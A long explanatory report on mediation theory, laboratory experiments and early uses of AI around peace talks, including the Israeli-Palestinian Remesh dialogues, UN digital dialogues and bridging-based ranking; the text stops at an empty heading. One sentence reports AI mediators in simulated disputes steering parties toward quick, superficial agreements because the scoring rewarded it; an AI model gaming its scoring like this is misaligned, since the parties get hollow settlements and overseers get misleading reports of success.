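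A neutral mediator doesn't care who holds the land. If B is bluffing, telling A so would encourage A to concede nothing, and the mediator would lose an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. The mediator would lose nothing by giving a false warning, and so will always say that B is serious, which gives A no reason to listen. A mediator who values the land as much as A does gains 18 points (0.9 × 20) from telling the truth and loses 5. This mediator will admit it when B is bluffing, so A can believe the mediator's warnings too. Too much bias would make the mediator's advice unreliable again, because a mediator who cared about the land four times as much as A does would urge A to stand firm even if B had a 60 per cent chance of fighting.

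The 1999 case is weaker evidence than it looks, because NATO had already been bombing Serbia for more than two months. Mediators may also gain credibility from sources other than bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments make more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose a deception. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a biased mediator is ineffective when the task is to persuade each side that the other will cooperate, and that a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference. *Biased Mediation* presents a model suggesting that biased and neutral mediators can be equally effective once both sides have accepted them. The safest conclusion is that neutrality alone doesn't make a mediator believable.

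### When hearing both sides adds nothing

Kydd assumes that the mediator has independent sources of information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a mediator who knows only what the parties reveal. In a version of their example, A and B dispute 100 points, and each has an even chance of winning them all in a war. War would cost A 10 points and B either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can demand 60 points, which B would accept in either case, or all 100, which B would accept only if its cost is 50. The larger demand brings A 70 points on average, so A chooses it despite the 50 per cent chance of war.

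If B's cost is 50, B gets nothing when A learns the truth, but 40 points when A mistakes it for a more determined opponent. So B will lie to any mediator who passes information on. B can safely be frank with a mediator who passes nothing on, but then A's demand stays the same. Fey and Ramsay prove that this dilemma holds for mediators with any bias and for any number of private meetings. The two sides can achieve nothing through such a mediator that they couldn't achieve by talking directly.

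The proof assumes that the secrets concern costs or resolve, that either side can refuse a deal, and that the mediator can't offer rewards or threaten punishments. It doesn't cover mediators who have private information of their own. In 1990, for example, the US envoy Robert Gates shared American intelligence and the results of war games with Indian and Pakistani leaders to show that neither country would gain from a war. The model assumes that both sides already have all public information, so an AI system that had only read more news reports than the negotiators would not qualify, although in practice it might notice something important that they had missed.

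Fey and Ramsay compare mediation with direct talks, which enemies may refuse to hold. A government that won't meet with rebels can still send them messages through a go-between. The mediator may then be useful simply because there is no other channel.

### How a mediator can use secrecy

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that the two sides hide their strength. A government's prospects in a war depend on its enemy's strength but not on its enemy's costs. A mediator can therefore make a strong side more willing to settle by leaving it unsure whether its opponent is also strong.

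*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a version of this model with simple numbers. Two players dispute 100 points, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War destroys 30 points. A strong player wins the remaining 70 against a weak one, while players of equal strength get 35 each. The players privately report their strength to a mediator, who follows a rule they both know.

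| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 points each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times in eight; otherwise proposes 50 each |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each half the time; otherwise walks out, and war follows |

If the players are honest and accept every proposal, war happens only after a walkout, so there is peace 87.5 per cent of the time. A strong player who knew that the other was weak would reject 50 points and take 70 by force. But after a proposal of 50, the chance that the opponent is also strong is four in seven, so fighting would bring an average of:

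4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50

The strong player therefore gains nothing by refusing. The walkouts discourage weak players from claiming to be strong, because a weak player who fights a strong one gets nothing. If the mediator's proposals always revealed what the other player had reported, the best possible rule would keep the peace only 80 per cent of the time.

Hörner and colleagues also prove that a mediator of this kind can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a ruling. But the mediator must be willing to end talks with two strong opponents even when another proposal might have prevented a war. Hörner and colleagues concede that without that commitment, mediation may work no better than direct talks. Kydd had already objected that models of this type treat the mediator as an automaton, whereas a real diplomat who wanted peace would keep trying. An AI mediator could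 be such an automaton if both sides trusted its operator not to change its rule at the last moment.

### A computer follows the rule

Casella and colleagues tried this with 144 people, mostly students, in a Columbia University laboratory. In some rounds the players exchanged messages directly. In others they reported to a computer that followed the rule, or to a fellow participant who could propose anything or walk out. These are the results when strong and weak players were equally common.

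| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Disputes that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% |

People were more honest with the computer, as the theory predicts, but they did not fight less. Weak players still lied often enough to cause extra walkouts, and honest strong players rejected more than a third of the proposals of 50 points. Under the rule, a strong player gains nothing by refusing if everyone is honest, but refusing becomes the better choice as soon as the player expects some lies.

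In a second version, only a third of players were strong, and the best rule did not rely on keeping players in doubt. The computer again failed to beat direct messages, with 46 per cent of disputes ending in peace under the computer and 49 per cent under direct messages. Students playing for a few dollars are poor stand-ins for governments, and a rule designed to tolerate some lying might do better. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that frank private reports to a machine are enough to produce peace.

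### The price of honesty

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, published in 1983, implies that some mutually beneficial deals will fail under any bargaining rules. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. If both act in their own interest, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money, then no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever both would gain.

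In the standard example, each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best procedure that makes honesty worthwhile has to forgo every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 25 points, a quarter of the scale. If the object is worth 80 to the buyer and 60 to the seller, they don't trade, although a price of 70 would suit them both. Averaged over all possible pairs, perfect trading would create gains of 1/6 of the scale, and the best procedure creates 9/64:

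(9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32, or about 84 per cent

The failed trades make up about 44 per cent of the trades that would have helped both people, but only 16 per cent of the possible gains, because they are the least valuable ones. The lost gains matter more in a market, but the share of trades that fail would matter more if every failure meant a war.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the bargaining model of war, in which some settlement is always better for both sides than fighting. But like the forgone trades, the mediator's walkouts in the model by Hörner and colleagues mean losing some good deals to make lying less attractive.

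In 2026, people who design AI negotiation tools discussed online whether this limit would matter in practice. They accepted that negotiators would sometimes benefit from lying to an AI mediator, but hoped to make lying rarely worthwhile or hard to do well. One critic replied that the mediator might as well reward complete honesty and accept the lost deals, unless it could avoid the theorem's assumptions, for example by carrying information from one negotiation into the next, as credit scores do. A designer suggested that real negotiators, unlike the theorem's, can't calculate the best lie, so they might behave more honestly, but admitted that this might not work. Another suggested that reputation, repeated dealings, and adding more parties and issues to the talks could help, but had no theorem to show how much.

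The limits of human calculation are the least reassuring of these answers. The students in the laboratory miscalculated too, and this led to more war than the theory predicts. Governments could also ask their own AI advisers to work out the best lie. Reputation is more promising for mediators than for the parties, because a mediator may handle many disputes while two enemies may face a decision about war only once. Repeated meetings can also help if the parties are unsure what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) shows that a mediator who goes back and forth while each side gradually works this out can reach efficient settlements that a single round of mediation can't.

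### The record in real wars

Mediation is common. Kyle Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011), quoted by Casella and colleagues, reports that half of all wars between states and a third of international crises since the First World War involved it. It seems to have become more frequent after the Cold War. Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that mediators were involved in 30 per cent of crises from 1918 to 2001, but 46 per cent from 1990 onwards.

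Mediation's success rate is hard to state because researchers variously count a ceasefire, a partial agreement or the end of the dispute as success. Kydd cites Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one. Reaching a ceasefire is often the easier part. Nearly all the formal negotiations in Walter's earlier study of civil wars produced one, but many then collapsed.

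*The Study of Conflict Mediation by Political Scientists* (Social Science Space, 2012) introduces Beardsley's book on the mediation dilemma, which argues that mediation often stops the fighting but leaves a fragile peace. Outside pressure can persuade leaders to accept terms that they will stop supporting once the pressure ends. A mediator's record may therefore look good after six months and poor after ten years, so counting signed agreements is a bad way to measure how many wars mediation prevents.

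The effect is even harder to measure because mediators don't enter conflicts at random. Suppose mediators take on 100 difficult conflicts and settle 30, when only 20 would have ended without them. Of 100 easier conflicts with no mediator, 60 end. Comparing 30 with 60 makes mediation look harmful, although it settled ten extra conflicts. Mediation can also look more effective than it is if leaders invite a mediator only when they are already prepared to compromise.

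Burcu Savun tried to correct for this by estimating both where mediation occurs and where it succeeds. Fey and Ramsay report that, in Savun's results, the predicted chance of success was 1.4 per cent for mediators with no independent information about the parties and 39.7 per cent for those with the most. But Savun inferred a mediator's information from its embassies, trade and military alliances with the two sides, which are also sources of influence. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) makes a related argument for using experienced diplomats who know the country, the combatants and local civil society.

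Political scientists use "leverage" to mean a mediator's power to reward or punish the parties, for example through aid, weapons sales, sanctions or the threat of force. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes, mostly from 1945 to 1984. They found that carrying information between the parties had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, but that other activities the data count as mediation helped.

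They also cite an experiment that only partly supports them. In it, 212 students played out a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators who could change the payoffs shortened the crisis and improved the players' results. But pairs with a mediator who could only pass messages were still more likely to reach an agreement than pairs with no mediator, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such mediators add nothing.

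### What an AI system could add, and what it would lack

An AI system could give a human mediator drafts in several languages within minutes, test a proposal against every demand the parties have made, and search for trades across dozens of issues. This would help most when the parties want a deal and the obstacle is complexity or lack of time. It would help little when a government is lying about its army or expects its enemy to break the agreement.

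Secrecy is a more interesting advantage, because the mediator in the model by Hörner and colleagues depends on it. Human mediators talk to colleagues and write memoirs. Haig published an account of the Falklands talks in 1984, two years after the war. An AI system wouldn't write a memoir, but its operator may keep records, and a government with something to hide would have to trust the operator's staff, security and home country as well as the software.

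An AI system also has no career that depends on announcing a deal, so in principle it could walk away from bad terms more easily than an ambitious envoy. It would need careful training to do so, because in the simulated Chinese civil disputes, AI mediators sometimes steered the parties towards quick, superficial agreements when the scoring rewarded this. The company or government running the system may also want a success to announce.

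Money, troops and guarantees have to come from somewhere else. A mediator with money can partly overcome the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit by subsidising deals that would otherwise fail. After the 1978 Camp David talks, the United States supported peace between Egypt and Israel with large amounts of aid to both. Not every mediation needs leverage, and Hörner and colleagues note that single states make up less than a third of mediators in crises. But if each side fears being attacked by the other once it disarms, somebody has to make an attack more harmful to the attacker or less likely to succeed.

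An AI system could work for a government or international body that has those resources, though it would share its sponsor's reputation for bias. Angola's UNITA rebels wanted UN troops in place before they demobilised, and a better-drafted agreement would not have met that demand.

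## Has AI been used in talks about real wars?

There is no public record of an AI system mediating between governments or armed groups at war. But people have used AI in more limited ways around such talks. The United Nations has used it since 2020 to consult civilians in conflict zones. A 2024 project used it to help Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agree on joint demands, and in November 2026 a Russian envoy said that AI helps prepare for negotiations. Diplomats rarely discuss their methods during talks, so there may be other, undisclosed uses.

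Most accounts of these tools come from the people who built or ran them. These accounts often report how many people took part, which shows that the tools were used but not that they improved the talks. Showing that a tool works would require comparing talks that used it with similar talks that didn't, or tracing a particular concession or clause to something the tool produced, and no one appears to have done either for a war.

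### Three separate dialogues before a joint one

The best-documented project ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe working with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organisations in the region. They wanted to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. These people already worked for peace outside government, so diplomats would call the project track 2.

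Even these people were struggling to talk to one another. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed had damaged trust between them, and many doubted that a joint dialogue could achieve anything. The organisers therefore began with three separate dialogues: one for Israeli Jews, one for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and one for Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not fully identify with either of the other groups.

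Israeli Jews went first. Whichever group started had to take part without any sign of good faith from the others, and the organisers thought the more powerful side should take that risk.

About 100 people joined the separate dialogues. Each group described its values, its hopes for the future and its red lines, meaning words or actions that could make further dialogue impossible. These included things members would not do themselves and things they would not accept from the other side.

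Konya and colleagues found that each side's top three demands of the other matched a related commitment the other side had made. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Israeli Jews would not accept harm to Israeli citizens, and the Palestinians had ruled out supporting or justifying violence. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the Israeli objection to calls for Israel's destruction is paired with a Palestinian commitment not to refuse recognition of "the Israeli side", which is a different promise.

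One of the most useful ideas came from a conversation among a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators. They were reviewing a red line set by Israeli Jews, that no one should justify the attack of 7 October, and some worried that it would stop anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. They agreed to distinguish between justifying the attack, or claiming it was morally right, and explaining what caused it. Participants could then discuss causes without seeming to excuse the killing, and the same distinction later helped with other painful subjects.

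### From individual comments to a shared text

All four dialogues followed the same steps.

1. Participants joined a video call and then opened Remesh, an online platform that lets many people answer a question at once. They answered anonymously in their own words and voted on a sample of other people's answers. Those who had missed the call could take part over the next few days.
2. Software ranked the answers by their estimated acceptance across opposing groups. This is bridging-based ranking.
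3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in the highest-ranked answers, then wrote a clear statement of each one, keeping the participants' own phrases where possible.
4. Language experts compared these drafts with the original answers. Representatives of all sides then reviewed them, and the team revised the drafts until the representatives considered them fair.
5. The participants rated and ranked every statement themselves. The organisers counted these votes without any AI.

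The last step matters because the agreement rates in the second step are partly guesses. Nobody has time to vote on everyone else's answers. If 120 people each wrote one answer and voted on ten, they would cast 1,200 of the 14,400 possible votes, or about 8 per cent. Remesh uses matrix completion, a technique also used to recommend films, to predict each person's missing votes from the votes of people who voted similarly on other answers. These predictions are good enough to find promising statements, but participants would have had little reason to trust a result based on votes they had never cast.

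Joint reviews by Israelis and Palestinians gave them another reason for trust. The reviewers checked the questions before participants saw them and later checked the results of the final vote. The team that processed the data was based largely in the United States and Britain, but it also had Israeli and Palestinian members.

Language was a problem at every stage. The team tested its drafting system with instructions and examples in English, Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. In blind comparisons, native speakers always preferred statements from a version whose instructions and examples were in their own language. In the joint dialogue, Google Translate translated each answer into the other two languages as it arrived. Nobody could check the translations before people voted on them, so some participants may have voted on something slightly different from what the writer meant. Current models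 would probably make fewer translation mistakes.

Konya and colleagues estimate that the language model did in a few hours a drafting job that can take months when several parties must agree on sensitive wording. The model restated ideas that people had already proposed and that seemed to have support on all sides. This was a narrower role than that of the model in the Habermas Machine, which writes new compromises. Human organisers chose the questions, arranged the meetings and persuaded people to come.

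### How bridging-based ranking works

The simplest version uses max-min agreement, a statement's support in the group that likes it least. Suppose 80 people from one side and 20 from the other vote on a statement, and 95 per cent of the larger group agree but only 40 per cent of the smaller one. That makes 76 + 8 = 84 people out of 100, so overall support is 84 per cent. The max-min agreement is only 40 per cent. In symbols, where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s:

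max-min agreement of s = the smallest a(s, G) across all groups G

The name comes from ranking statements by this minimum and preferring those where it is highest. This gives a small group as much influence as a large one. A majority can't carry a statement by itself, as it can in the Habermas Machine's election, because a statement that one side rejects always has low max-min agreement. This suited the organisers, who expected groups of unequal size and did not want to turn people away to balance them.

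Max-min agreement becomes fragile when analysts divide people into many groups, for example by age, gender and religiosity as well as nationality. A single wrong prediction about one small group could eliminate a statement that most Israelis and Palestinians in the dialogue would have accepted. The team therefore added another method, from the Community Notes feature of the social network X. Users there write notes that add context to posts, and X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. The algorithm predicts each person's vote on each statement with this formula:

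predicted vote = μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ × fₛ

It counts agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, and looks for the values that best fit the votes people cast, with a penalty for extreme values.

- μ is how readily people in general agree with statements in general.
- iₚ adjusts for the individual, since some people agree with nearly everything and others with very little.
- iₛ is how much people agree with this statement regardless of which side they are on.
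- fₚ is the person's position on the main line of division, and fₛ is the statement's slant along the same line. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted vote. If they have opposite signs, it lowers the prediction.

The algorithm works out the main line of division from patterns in the votes, so nobody has to assign people to sides in advance. Suppose it finds 80 people with fₚ = 1 and 20 with fₚ = −1, and for simplicity let μ and every iₚ be zero. The table compares a partisan statement with a bridging one.

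| | Partisan statement | Bridging statement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement regardless of side (iₛ) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Slant (fₛ) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Predicted vote on the larger side | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Predicted vote on the smaller side | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of all 100 predicted votes | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The partisan statement has the higher average because the larger side likes it so much. The bridging statement has the higher iₛ, the figure Community Notes relies on. Konya and colleagues also penalised slant. They treated each statement as a point with coordinates fₛ and iₛ, and kept the statements within a set distance of (0, 2), which represents no slant and very high agreement. The bridging statement is about 1.5 from that point and the partisan one about 2.1. The team then pooled the statements it had kept with those that had passed a max-min threshold, so a statement needed to pass only one of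 the two tests.

Because both methods score each statement separately, they can miss agreements in which each side concedes something. Suppose one concession has the support of 90 per cent of Palestinians and 40 per cent of Israelis, and another has the reverse. Each has a max-min agreement of 40 per cent and would probably be discarded, although a package of the two might win 80 per cent on both sides. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find such agreements. They suggest letting a language model draft balanced packages for people to criticise and revise, much as the Habermas Machine does. This would be a large improvement for peace talks, since most settlements contain terms that one side would reject if they were offered alone.

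### What the peacebuilders agreed on

About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue, which produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. These are the results of the final vote, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Agreement in the least favourable group |
|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
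| Create an international fund to prepare for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise the trauma of both sides | 90% |
| **To people in the region** | |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
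| Form a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

Every published statement therefore had the support of at least 84 per cent of each group, and every demand to world leaders had at least 90 per cent. This is much stronger support than in the earlier example, where 84 per cent agreed overall but most of one group disagreed.

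Participants also ranked the demands, and the ceasefire came first by a wide margin. The team used the Dowdall score, which gives a demand one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. It averaged the scores within each group and then across the groups, so that each group counted equally. The ceasefire scored 0.88 out of 1, and no other demand scored above 0.33. A participant who did not rank the ceasefire first could give it at most half a point, so at least about three quarters of participants must have ranked it first, counting each group equally.

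Most of the statements are broad. The one that names the most contested policies, occupation and settlement expansion, had the lowest support. The statement with the highest support endorses self-determination for both peoples but leaves open the borders, the status of Jerusalem and who would provide security. The ceasefire demand also leaves open who would move first. Konya and colleagues recognise that people on different sides agree more easily on vague or inoffensive statements than on specific ones, so a method that rewards only agreement will tend to find statements that are too vague for a peace treaty. They would like a way to score how concrete a statement is and combine that with the bridging score.

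The participants were also unusually likely to agree because they were volunteers already committed to peacebuilding. Konya and colleagues warn against treating the participants' views as those of Israelis or Palestinians in general. A settler organisation or an armed faction might have rejected most of the list.

The published results are also selective. To avoid giving anyone material to stir up division, the team released only those findings from the separate dialogues that helped bring about the joint one, and only those joint statements it had meant for the public. It published no vote totals for individual sides. This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot tell how many statements failed or how large each group was. Group size matters because in a group of 15, for example, one vote changes the agreement rate by nearly seven percentage points.

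There was no control group. A skilled human team with a shared document and a translator might have produced the same ten statements, though probably more slowly. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research, and they aren't outside evaluators, since Konya works for Remesh and co-author Wasim Almasri works for ALLMEP. They show that a language model can take part in drafting between people from two sides of an active war without the process collapsing. They also report that participants found common ground when many people in the field had thought this unlikely. The separate dialogues, the joint reviews and ALLMEP's existing relationships may have contributed more to these results than the software did.

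The organisers chose to write demands to world leaders because ALLMEP already dealt with governments and the media. They turned the five demands into a joint letter for ALLMEP's briefings and advocacy, and its member organisations could use the other five statements in their own public messages. Konya and colleagues do not report a response from any government, and there seems to be no later public account of one. A ceasefire would be poor evidence of the letter's influence, because many governments were already calling for one in mid-2024. The letter's effect on the inclusion of civil society would be easier to trace, because ALLMEP could record which officials invited its members to talks after reading the letter.

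### UN digital dialogues in Libya and Yemen

UN mediators were already using Remesh before the Israeli-Palestinian project, in sessions the UN calls digital dialogues. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. According to CMI (2026), a Finnish peace mediation organisation, the UN has adapted the platform for more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan and Guatemala. Senior UN officials put questions to as many as 1,000 people at a time, who answer in their own languages and dialects, and the results arrive during the session.

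A digital dialogue is a consultation with people who don't command the armed groups, and the software doesn't carry offers between those who do. But it could still help a mediator. Fey and Ramsay's proof that a go-between adds nothing applies to mediators who know only what the parties tell them, and a mediator who has heard from 1,000 civilians knows more. If faction leaders insist that their community would never accept a ceasefire, the mediator could have evidence that it would.

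The leaders can reply that the sample is worthless, and they may have a point. Joining an online session requires a phone, a connection and enough confidence to speak, so 1,000 volunteers may be less representative than 200 randomly chosen people. For future dialogues, Konya and colleagues suggest letting a mixed group develop the statements online, then holding the final vote by telephone and in person among a properly drawn sample. This would cost more but make the result harder to dismiss.

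Libya provides the closest link between digital dialogues and official talks. Stephanie Williams, a senior UN official who led the mediation there, ran the dialogues during ceasefire negotiations, and the two main sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020. However, an offensive against the capital, Tripoli, had failed a few months earlier, giving both sides military reasons to stop fighting. No published account seems to identify a clause or concession that came out of the dialogues. In an entry published by IRCAI, an AI research centre that works with UNESCO, the project's own team reasonably called the dialogues a technical success because each had capacity for up to 1,000 people.

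The internet also made Williams's work harder. In Costa's interview *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, Williams describes how online hate speech, disinformation and foreign interference deepened divisions and endangered women who were negotiating or working for peace. People facing such threats might avoid a digital dialogue, or give guarded answers even when the organisers promise anonymity.

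Libya's later history suggests that a lack of consultation was not the main obstacle to a settlement. In June 2026, the UN envoy Hanna Tetteh told the Security Council that a separate Structured Dialogue among Libyans had produced nearly 600 recommendations, according to a bulletin from UNSOH, the UN's support office in Haiti. She described it as one of the most inclusive statements of Libyan priorities in years. Yet the country was still working towards elections and unified institutions, and she warned that economic trouble, misinformation and insecurity could stall progress. Libya's leaders had plenty of information about what the public wanted but much weaker incentives to act on it, and a better summary of public opinion would not change those incentives.

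CMI's *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025) makes similar claims about Yemen, crediting AI tools with improving participation and inclusion there, "thereby enhancing peace processes". The improvement in participation is plausible, since an online session can reach people who can't safely travel to a meeting. But the paper also assumes that wider participation improves a peace process, which may be true in the long run but needs its own evidence. A mediator could begin to gather that evidence by writing down the planned agenda before a dialogue, then recording afterwards what changed and why.

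Researchers have also applied machine learning to dialogue transcripts from the Yemen negotiations, to help mediators follow the issues and the parties' changing positions. Accord, a publication on peace processes, reports that the UN's Innovation Cell has been experimenting with similar uses. The cell runs the digital dialogues and tests new technology for the UN's political department. Such a system could search hundreds of pages for places where two delegations had moved closer without noticing. It might be more useful in formal talks than a mass consultation, because it analyzes what the negotiators themselves have said.

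Independent evaluation is scarce, and some of the best-informed writers have been involved in the work. *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, by Wählisch and Kufus, offers a framework for choosing among digital dialogue tools according to the number of participants, their digital skills, the security risks and how much of the work AI does. The Belfer Center at Harvard identifies Wählisch as a former head of the Innovation Cell. His experience makes the framework more practical, but outside researchers would still need to study whether the dialogues changed anything.

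### Officials and professional negotiators

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI certainly helps people prepare for negotiations. According to *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, he said that users can load data into a neural network, ask what a diplomatic agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He suggested that Russian models could even help to prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but added that people must always check the output.

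That report doesn't mention Ukraine. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), says the same remarks were about drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. This is plausible, since Dmitriev has been one of Russia's negotiators on the war. But the outlet notes that he did not name the models he uses, and it gives no example of a clause that AI had changed. He was speaking at an AI conference hosted by the Russian bank Sberbank, where he had an obvious incentive to praise Russian technology. The remarks are fair evidence that a senior negotiator uses AI or wants people to think he does, but they don't show whether it has helped the negotiations.

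Even if Dmitriev did use AI in this way, the AI was advising one side, not mediating. According to 24 Канал, he also suggested asking how an agreement could resolve Russia's fears; a mediator would have asked about Ukraine's too. Such advice might still help if it led a government to drop a demand it didn't need. But it might also make a government hold on to its demands more firmly, since a government that asks AI for better arguments for its own position will probably get them. In Bergen and Kraus's study, students who prepared with an AI system came away slightly more attached to the disputed issues.

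Drafting may not be able to remove the main obstacles in this war, which include two commitment problems. 24 Канал reports that two days earlier Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, had said that Russia fears a build-up of forces near its borders and that Ukraine will not accept a deal without proper guarantees against another attack.

Officials have used AI to find common ground in at least one setting other than war. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate secretariat's campus in Bonn for a live session with AI support. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that this helped them set priorities and find shared positions faster. This is closer to AI mediation than Dmitriev's example because the system served several governments at once. But countries preparing a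 common position have much more reason to be frank with one another than enemies do, and showing that AI sped up the work would require a comparison with a meeting that had no AI.

Publicly known examples of training in AI are more common than examples of its use in live talks. The UN DPPA Innovation Cell teaches the UN's political officers to use generative AI to analyse conflicts, prepare briefings and combine information from many sources. In September 2026 the Conflux Center, which works on conflict resolution, ran an online course on AI with the Open Knowledge Foundation for staff from governments and bodies such as the UN and the African Union. *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), the foundation's newsletter announcing the course, quotes Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser and co-founder of the centre: "In conflict resolution, you need superior human intelligence."

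Senior practitioners seem to agree on what role AI should have in mediation. *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), a report based on discussions with experienced mediators, describes AI as a way to help human-led teams analyse conflicts, come up with new ideas and carry out agreements. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, report on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators said that their greatest difficulties were the number of actors in modern conflicts and the scattered information about them. Current language models can plausibly ease both problems. The participants worried about trust, confidentiality and the risk of a system misrepresenting what a party had said. Such an error could do a lot of damage in caucus mediation, because the other side would have no way to notice it.

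There is little data on how many negotiators already use AI. The AI Negotiation Forum, a network of practitioners and researchers, ran a global survey in October and November 2026 and plans to discuss the findings at a meeting on 10 January 2027. The closest figures are for humanitarian workers. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026), 95 per cent of respondents had used AI for work and three in four used it daily or weekly, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had widely integrated it. People who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true rates of use may be lower. If mediators are similar, many already use AI without clear rules on which confidential material they may enter.

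Rules and tests are still at an early stage. Giovanardi (2025), in *AI in peacebuilding and mediation*, describes a workshop at Geneva Peace Week that discussed a code of conduct for responsible use. Atalan and colleagues recommend building evaluations specifically for mediation and forming secure partnerships between mediation organisations and foreign ministries. They would start by piloting a scenario simulator that mediators could use to explore how the parties might react to a proposal before making it. Such a tool would be fairly easy to test on past negotiations, provided the model had not learned their outcomes in training.

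## Does agreement in groups of five carry over to nations and armed factions?

Only in part. AI systems can probably gather and combine views from far more people than the five or so in a Habermas Machine group. But a peace agreement differs from a group statement in other ways that matter more. "Scaling up" the small-group results could mean any of these changes:

- More people take part.
- The participants have more to lose.
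- They misstate their views to get a better result.
- They negotiate for other people, who can reject the deal.
- The agreement has to last for years.

Most of the research so far concerns the number of people.

### More people

The political scientist James Fishkin described the difficulty of involving large numbers of people as a trilemma, which Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Agora*. A democratic process should count everyone equally, include as many people as possible and get them to think carefully, but it can usually manage only two of these. An election counts millions of people equally but doesn't make them study the issues. An online forum can include many people who argue at length, but organised groups may dominate it. A deliberative poll, in which a representative sample studies and discusses an issue, achieves equality and careful thought but includes few people.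 The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes one in which 175 voters met for a weekend.

According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a sample of the public that deliberates shows what the entire public would think under good conditions. That can help a government choose a policy, but it helps less with a peace deal, because the millions of people who didn't take part still have their old opinions when the deal is announced.

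In their 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, DeepMind researchers argue that AI could ease the trilemma. No human mediator could combine 1,000 written opinions, but the amount of text that leading language models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. The researchers warn that a system seeking a huge group's endorsement might write something short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind the text.

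One proposal for larger groups is to split them into small ones. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has tested this plan.

Merging in rounds could also distort the result, as electoral districts sometimes do. Suppose 1,000 people sit at tables of ten, with the tables grouped into ten clusters of ten. Each table and then each cluster has one vote, and a simple majority decides at every level. Six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, only 216 in all, could then carry the final text. Three dissenters at every table, 300 in all, would lose every vote. Critique rounds might reduce both effects, but it is unclear how much of an objection would survive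 three rounds of merging.

A study with many participants can also consist of many small conversations. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of reasoning and respect, and the benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. A language model scored the discussions, though people checked a sample. The chatbot exercise could be a good way to prepare delegates for talks, but the study isn't evidence about a discussion among a thousand people.

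### Several statements in place of one

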